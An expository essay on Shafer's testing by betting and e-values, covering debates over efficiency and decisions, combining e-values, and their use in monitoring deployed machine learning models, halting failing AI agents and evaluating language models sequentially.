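Shafer added that the score needed to discredit a forecaster depends partly on the players' reputations. Cautious, expert betting over many rounds is more persuasive than a careless bet that happened to win. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with a feature Dawid had identified as central to the method, that the payoff counts as evidence without any adjustment for where it came from.

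### Do bettors want to win too much?

Hennig also feared that a scientist who thinks of a study as a bet will hope for the result that wins it. Journals already reward significant results, which Hennig considered one of the main problems with conventional tests. Shafer replied that scientists should try very hard to win their bets, even when they are testing their own predictions. He proposed to correct the incentive by having journals accept studies on the basis of their implied targets, before the results are known.

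This works only if referees also judge the alternative. In the earlier normal examples, with a standard deviation of 10, an alternative mean of 20 gave an implied target of 7.4. A researcher could raise the target to about 3000 by naming a mean of 40, without collecting more data. If the true mean is 20, the bet based on 40 has an even chance of losing money. Power calculations have the same weakness, because an optimistic guess about the effect makes a small study look powerful. Preventing such inflated targets would therefore depend mostly on Shafer's other requirement, that the alternative be plausible.

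Researchers could also cheat, for example by hiding their losing bets. In lecture slides, Grünwald (2025) says "e-hacking" is possible but harder than the equivalent abuse of p-values.

### How much more data does a betting score need?

Martin objected on technical grounds that betting scores lose efficiency. By Markov's inequality, a score of 20 guarantees a p-value of at most 0.05 when the score is the test statistic, but a p-value of 0.05 usually comes with a score far below 20.

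Suppose that a statistic z is normal with standard deviation 1, and that its mean is 0 under the null hypothesis and μ under the alternative. The likelihood-ratio score is

exp(μz − μ²/2).

For a given z this is highest when μ = z, where it equals exp(z²/2). So even a bettor who chose the best possible alternative needs a z of at least √(2 ln 20), or about 2.45, to score 20. A one-sided 5% test rejects at 1.645. The expected value of z grows with the square root of the sample size, so raising it from 1.645 to 2.45 takes about 2.2 times as much data. For both methods to succeed 80% of the time, the bettor needs about 1.75 times as much data as the tester.

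In his reply, Shafer praised Martin's work on p-values but did not address this drawback. He took it up later, in the discussion of *Safe Testing* by Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen, who had written that testing with e-values requires more data. Shafer thought they had conceded too much. Once statisticians correct p-values for hindsight, he wrote, "e-values do not need more data to catch up". In *Authors' Reply to the Discussion of 'Safe Testing'* (2025), Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen agreed and explained that they had meant tests that only accept or reject. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) likewise rejects any comparison of 1/p with an e-value on the same scale.

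Shafer's conversion rule, 1/√p − 1, supports him. It gives a score of 20 only when p is about 0.0023 or less, whereas a z of 2.45 corresponds to a p-value of 0.0072. But a test whose 5% level was fixed in advance needs no correction for hindsight. It is already a fair bet that pays 20 when z passes 1.645, and Martin's objection holds when the comparison is with that test. However, this all-or-nothing bet pays nothing when z is 1.64.

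How strong the data must be to yield a high betting score also depends on how much the bettor knows about the likely effect. Greenland challenged Grünwald and colleagues to find a good e-value for a chi-squared statistic with one degree of freedom, a standard two-sided test. Their best likelihood ratio reached 20 at a p-value of 0.007. When they spread the bet over a very wide range of effect sizes, the ratio reached 20 only at a p-value of 0.0007.

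A bettor can recover much of the loss by stopping as soon as the score is high enough. In a tutorial on e-values, Ly, Boehm and colleagues stress that early stopping saves resources and reduces the risk to participants in clinical trials. Suppose that the true effect is a fifth of a standard deviation and the bettor has guessed it correctly. A conventional one-sided 5% test needs about 155 observations for an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis. A betting score calculated once, at the end, needs about 270 for the same chance of reaching 20. A bettor who checks after every observation reaches 20 after about 156 observations on average. But some runs will take much longer, and if the null hypothesis is true the score will probably never reach 20, so the researcher also needs to limit the number of observations.

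### Is testing the right task?

Nick Longford wanted to abandon hypothesis testing because it ignores the consequences of error. He proposed a common currency for costs, errors and knowledge, so that one could add up the losses. Kuldeep Kumar gave the example of an investor, who may lose 100 times as much by mistaking a failing company for a sound one as by making the opposite mistake. Shafer supported decision theory for such problems, but he thought that even Longford might sometimes want to check how well his expectations were predicting what happened.

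Chloe Krakauer and Kenneth Rice, whose Bayesian analysis had agreed with Shafer's three examples, treat a significance test as a choice among three options: declare the effect positive, declare it negative, or make no decision. The loss is 2 for a wrong sign, 0 for a correct one, and α for no decision. Declaring a sign therefore has the lower expected loss only if the probability that it is wrong is below α/2, or 2.5% when α is 5%. Shafer thought this would help in some cases, but he replied that people who later test the same theory will want to know how much evidence has accumulated, and they can't learn that from an earlier researcher's decision.

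*Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022), by Grünwald, argues that e-values can both serve as evidence and guide decisions in a wide range of circumstances. Suppose that wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis incurs a loss of 1/α, and that the decision-maker rejects it whenever the score S is at least 1/α. The loss from a wrong rejection is then at most S, and S averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. So the expected loss is at most 1, even if the decision-maker chooses α after seeing the data. The same argument fails for p-values, because 1/p has an infinite expected value.

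Osimani asked whether testing by betting could also use prior information, as a Bayesian analysis does. Shafer preferred to keep the methods apart: "No sense in trying to use a screw driver as a saw." He suggested calling what betting does "prediction testing" and regarded it as one of the statistician's tasks, alongside making predictions, designing experiments and reaching decisions.

Priyantha Wijayatunga asked what purpose testing serves when a discrepancy is negligible. In one set of about 104 million trials, 50.018% were successes, and a test of the hypothesis that the true rate is 50% gives a p-value below 0.01. Betting has the same problem, since a bet on a rate of 50.02% would have scored about 600. Shafer replied that the implied alternative shows when a difference is too small to matter, and that one can bet against a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Against the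 null hypothesis that the rate lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, a bet on any rate outside that range would have lost money.

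## How do betting scores relate to e-values, and how do they monitor machine learning systems?

An e-variable is a nonnegative quantity, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. Its observed value is called an e-value. When the null hypothesis is a single distribution, an e-variable is a bet in Shafer's sense and the e-value is its betting score, except that the expected value may be below 1, as if the bettor had paid too much for the bet.

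Vladimir Vovk introduced the name "e-value" in 2019. The "e" stands for expectation, as the "p" in "p-value" stands for probability. He and Shafer had earlier called such scores Bayes factors, a term Vovk came to consider "utterly confusing to Bayesians". Shafer still prefers his own terms because they separate an action, the bet, from its result, the betting score.

### Testing many distributions at once

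Many null hypotheses contain more than one distribution. The claim that a model errs at most 5% of the time, for example, covers every error rate from 0 to 5%. To test such a composite hypothesis, Shafer imagines a separate bet against each member and reports the smallest score. An e-value is defined as a single payoff whose expected value is no more than its price, whichever member is true. Peter Grünwald proved in the discussion of Shafer's paper that the two definitions agree.

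Let S_θ be the bet against member θ, and let S be the smallest of these bets for each outcome. S never exceeds S_θ, so its expected value under θ is at most that of S_θ, which is at most 1. This holds for every θ, so S is an e-variable. Conversely, any e-variable can serve as the bet against every member. Each of these bets is valid, and their minimum is the e-variable itself.

A Bayes factor averages the probability of the data over a prior distribution on each hypothesis and takes the ratio of the averages. If the null hypothesis is composite, the expected value of this ratio is 1 on average over the prior, but it can exceed 1 for particular members. Suppose that a coin lands heads either 50% or 70% of the time under the null hypothesis, with equal prior weight, and 90% of the time under the alternative. The average null probability of heads is 60%, so the Bayes factor after one toss is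 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for heads and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for tails. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, the expected value is

0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 1.125.

Someone who bought this payoff for $1 would expect to profit from betting against a true hypothesis. Putting all the prior weight on the 70% coin solves the problem, because the expected value is then 1 for that coin and about 0.81 for the fair one. Grünwald reported more generally that, for any prior on the alternative, one can construct a matching prior on the null hypothesis that makes the Bayes factor an e-value.

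An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose value is an e-value whenever one stops. Sceptic's capital is an e-process, and Ville's inequality holds for every e-process.

### Combining e-values

Ruodu Wang, a statistician at the University of Waterloo, pointed out in the same discussion that the average of several e-values is an e-value no matter how they depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If two analysts study the same data and obtain scores of 30 and 2, averaging gives a combined score of 16. Multiplying the scores would give 60, but this is valid only if each bet is fair given the results of the earlier ones. Wang added that, when the dependence is unknown, essentially no other symmetric rule does better than averaging.

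Aaditya Ramdas described an advantage of e-values for researchers who test many hypotheses at once and want to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of their rejections that are mistaken. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, uses p-values and needs a correction if these may depend on each other in arbitrary ways. Wang and Ramdas's version uses e-values and doesn't need the correction. With K hypotheses and a target rate α, it rejects the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all of these e-values are at least K/(αk). For example, with 100 hypotheses and a target of 10%, rejecting five hypotheses requires five e-values of at least 200.

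If the procedure rejects R hypotheses, each of them has an e-value e of at least K/(αR). Each mistaken rejection therefore adds 1/R, which is at most αe/K, to the share of rejections that are mistaken. The e-value of a true null hypothesis has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K true nulls, so the expected share is at most α. This proof holds however the e-values depend on one another.

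### Evidence that nobody planned to collect

An e-value is always the value of an e-variable, but Shafer insists that a betting score can exist without one. When one experiment's result inspires a new experiment, he counts the product of the two experiments' scores as a betting score, although nobody declared a bet with that payoff. He was "not tempted" to imagine a demigod who knew from the outset how probable each later experiment was and placed one grand bet.

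Shafer later examined whether Cournot's principle could justify such a score without mentioning bets. He extended the principle from a single event to a nonnegative variable with expected value 1, then to a martingale chosen in advance, and then to tests that the statistician improvises along the way. In the final version, researchers can also improvise the probabilities. After each result, they may design a new experiment, state a distribution for its outcome and choose a new variable to test that distribution. This version draws on Philip Dawid's argument that the probabilities of things that might have happened, but did not, should not matter.

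The extension justifies the same product of scores, but Shafer judged it "overly complex, ill-motivated, and impossible to teach without reference to betting". It is also less general, because it requires a full probability distribution in every round, whereas one can bet against a forecaster who gives only an estimate. When full distributions are available, the two principles lead to the same scores, so the choice between them depends largely on which is easier to explain.

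Systems that monitor machine learning models rarely need this freedom. Their designers usually fix the betting rule before the data arrive, so Ville's inequality applies directly.

### Checking a deployed model

A model that worked well in testing can deteriorate in use because the world changes. Engineers therefore check it repeatedly, but ordinary tests do not account for repeated checks. A team that tests a fresh batch of cases every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing has changed.

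Suppose that a company promises an error rate of at most 5%. A bettor's capital doubles whenever the model makes an error, and each correct answer multiplies it by 18/19, or about 0.947. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the expected factor is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1.

At error rates below 5%, the expected factor by which each bet multiplies the capital is below 1, so the capital is an e-process against the composite hypothesis that the error rate is at most 5%. The team can check the capital after every case, indefinitely, and if it raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%. The cases need not be independent, as long as the chance of an error, given everything so far, never exceeds 5%.

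The bet's implied alternative is an error rate of 10%. If that is the true rate, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of 0.0207 per case, so the capital reaches 20 times the stake after roughly 145 labelled cases. The result depends heavily on luck, since 15 errors in 145 cases would leave the bettor with about 29 times the stake, but 10 errors would leave only 0.7 times the stake.

In 2022, Podkopaev and Ramdas used anytime-valid methods to track the risk, or average loss, of a deployed model.

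#### Choosing the bet

The bet in this example breaks even at an error rate of about 7.2%. If the true rate is 6%, the company has broken its promise, but the bettor will probably lose money. A smaller bet would do better against small violations and worse against large ones.

The bettor can adjust the bet as data arrive. A common rule is to choose the bet size that would have earned the most so far. In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) identified a weakness in this rule when the bettor is also learning what to look for. Because early predictions are poor, past earnings are a bad guide to what the current prediction can earn. Their method leaves out each past observation in turn, fits a prediction to the rest and calculates what that prediction would have earned on the observation left out.

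Xu and colleagues tested this on problems such as distinguishing two sets of images, running each test 1,000 times. When they restrained early bets, their method did at least as well as the standard strategies and raised the detection rate by over 5% on some problems. They did not test a deployed model. The method also assumes independent observations from an unchanging distribution, so the gains may be smaller when a model deteriorates gradually.

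#### Finding the labels

The bettor's capital changes only when someone finds out whether the model was right. If the company labels one case in 100, chosen at random, collecting 145 labels takes 14,500 cases. If it labels only the cases that customers complain about, the bettor is testing the error rate among those cases rather than among all cases.

Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, use unlabelled cases as well as labelled ones. They fit a predictor to a small labelled batch, apply it to a larger unlabelled one and summarise the predictions in a positive number. They repeat the procedure on M data sets simulated from the null hypothesis. The payoff is M + 1 times the real data set's share of the sum of all M + 1 numbers. If the null hypothesis is true, the real data set is interchangeable with the simulated ones, so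 its expected share is 1/(M + 1) and the expected payoff is 1, however inaccurate the predictor is.

To test with fewer labels whether a model's accuracy has changed, Tenzer and colleagues assume that the cases it gets right still look the same as before, and so do the cases it gets wrong. If the inputs have changed in some other way, the bettor can make money even though the accuracy has not changed. The method also requires simulating the null hypothesis, and an inaccurate simulation can raise the rate of false alarms.

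### Detecting a change in calibration

A long period of good performance also delays the detection of a later decline. Suppose the error rate of the company's model is only 2% for 1,000 cases and then rises to 10%. By then the bettor has lost almost everything, and needs about 2,040 further cases, instead of 145, to reach a betting score of 20.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) deals with this by dividing the stake among bets that start at different times. The bet that starts at case t gets 1/(t(t + 1)) of the stake, and these fractions add up to 1. In the error-rate example, the bet that starts at case 1,001 has only about a millionth of the stake, but it alone would bring the total to 20 after about 810 cases. Bets that start at nearby cases shorten the wait.

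Farran's system, PITMonitor, monitors calibration, the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and what happens. For each case, it records where the outcome fell in the predicted distribution. A value of 0.9 means the model gave a 90% probability to outcomes no higher than the actual one. The null hypothesis is that these values are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Bad calibration from the start therefore need not cause an alarm, but a change in calibration may, even if it is an improvement.

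PITMonitor bets on the rank of each new value among all the values so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. It divides the scale of ranks into 100 equal bins and spreads its money across them according to where earlier ranks fell. If the new rank falls in a bin that holds 2% of the money, the total doubles, because that bin's probability under the null hypothesis is 1%.

The use of ranks comes from conformal prediction, which Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book. Farran relies on the later survey by Ramdas, Grünwald, Vovk and Shafer for the betting. Ramdas noted in the discussion of Shafer's paper that Abraham Wald's textbook from the 1940s already contains a test that bets on an estimate from earlier data.

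Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 synthetic data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams, within its limit of 5%, and detected the change in the other 96.2%. On average, it took 77 cases to detect an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small region of the inputs and spread.

An older detector, ADWIN, did better on all of these measures. Its false alarm rate was 0.9%, and its delays were 27, 27 and 115 cases. But its guarantee covers only one window of data at a time, so false alarms can accumulate over an unlimited stream. Four other detectors raised false alarms in about 90% of streams or more, although Farran ran them at their default settings. The case for PITMonitor therefore rests more on its long-run guarantee than on its speed. That guarantee assumes the stream is stable before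 the change, which was true of the synthetic data but may not be true of a live system.

Long quiet periods remain a problem for PITMonitor despite the staggered bets. Its estimate of where ranks fall becomes slow to change, and it ranks later cases against a group that gradually takes in the new ones. The signal can therefore fade before the capital reaches 20. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the estimate periodically.

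PITMonitor can estimate when a change occurred. Its average error was 1.2 cases for abrupt changes and 6.8 for gradual ones, but about 1,839 for spreading ones. It does not identify the cause, which might be that a hospital has begun to see older patients or that the same symptoms have begun to indicate a different disease.

*WATCH* (2025) addresses this problem with weighted conformal martingales. An ordinary conformal martingale is the capital from a series of bets against the hypothesis that the data arrive in random order, so it can grow when the patient population gets older, even if the model still diagnoses patients well. With weights, the monitor can adjust for such a change while the model is in use and help diagnose a decline in performance. Engineers must still trace the statistical change to its source, such as a new clinic or a faulty instrument.

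### Stopping an AI agent that is going wrong

When an AI agent works through a task in steps, a second model, called a verifier, can score each step. A low score suggests trouble, but stopping the agent whenever the score falls below some level gives no guarantee about how often this will stop an agent that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the scores into a sequential test of the null hypothesis that the agent will succeed. The ideal bet is the probability of the scores so far among failing runs, divided by their probability among successful runs.

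Nobody knows these probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs. Suppose that 60% of past runs succeeded and that, after three steps, a classifier gives the present run a 20% chance of success. The estimated ratio is

(0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6.

Shafer recommends the likelihood ratio as the bet, but here the ratio is only an estimate, so its expected value under the null hypothesis may exceed 1, in which case Ville's inequality gives no guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues instead take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest ratio each run reached, and set the threshold so that few such runs would cross it. This step resembles conformal prediction and works for any score, whether or not it is a bet. With their settings, limiting false alarms to 10% requires at least 49 successful runs, and the new runs must resemble the old ones.

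They tested the method with three agents on six sets of mathematical problems and general questions. The results below use a 40% limit on false alarms and come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verifier's score alone | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a threshold from past runs | 12% | 36% |
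| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The comparison supports using both the ratio and a threshold set from past runs. The ratio detects far more failures than the verifier's score does with such a threshold, and the threshold keeps false alarms within the limit. But a 40% limit is too loose for many purposes. On a set of math problems, stopping early with E-valuator cut token use to 84% of the original but also lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

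These are benchmark results, so they don't show that the software is used in production. Its public availability makes such use possible but doesn't show that it occurs.

### Evaluating a language model one question at a time

Evaluators often want to estimate a new language model's average accuracy on a large set of questions without asking all of them. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use betting to decide when they have asked enough. For every possible accuracy m, they bet against the hypothesis that the true average is m. The values that the bets have not discredited form what Shafer calls a warranty set. The evaluator can check this set after every question and stop as soon as it is narrow enough.

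In the simplest case, the evaluator chooses questions at random and knows nothing about their difficulty. To test whether the model's accuracy is 70%, she might multiply the capital by 1.15 for a right answer and by 0.65 for a wrong one. The expected factor at 70% is 0.7 × 1.15 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 1. If the model is right 90% of the time, the capital grows by about 9% per question in the long run.

Hsu and Shekhar improve on this by using the records of earlier models to help predict which questions the new model will get right. They compare two kinds of bet. One follows the example above but corrects each answer for the predicted difficulty of the question. The other is a likelihood ratio between the predicted pattern of right answers and the closest pattern with average accuracy m. If the predictions are correct, the likelihood ratio has the highest expected logarithm of any valid bet. The guarantee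 holds even when the predictions are wrong, but the set of remaining values then shrinks more slowly.

The predictions can also guide the choice of questions, but in experiments on synthetic data, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the adaptive rules. One reason is that a rarely chosen question has a large effect on the estimate when it comes up, so the bettor must always hold money back in case it does. In the 70% example, the factors of 1.15 and 0.65 correspond to a bet of size 0.5. The largest permitted bet on a higher accuracy has a size of about 0.59 under uniform sampling. If the evaluator makes one question ten times less likely than under uniform sampling, this limit falls to about 0.09.
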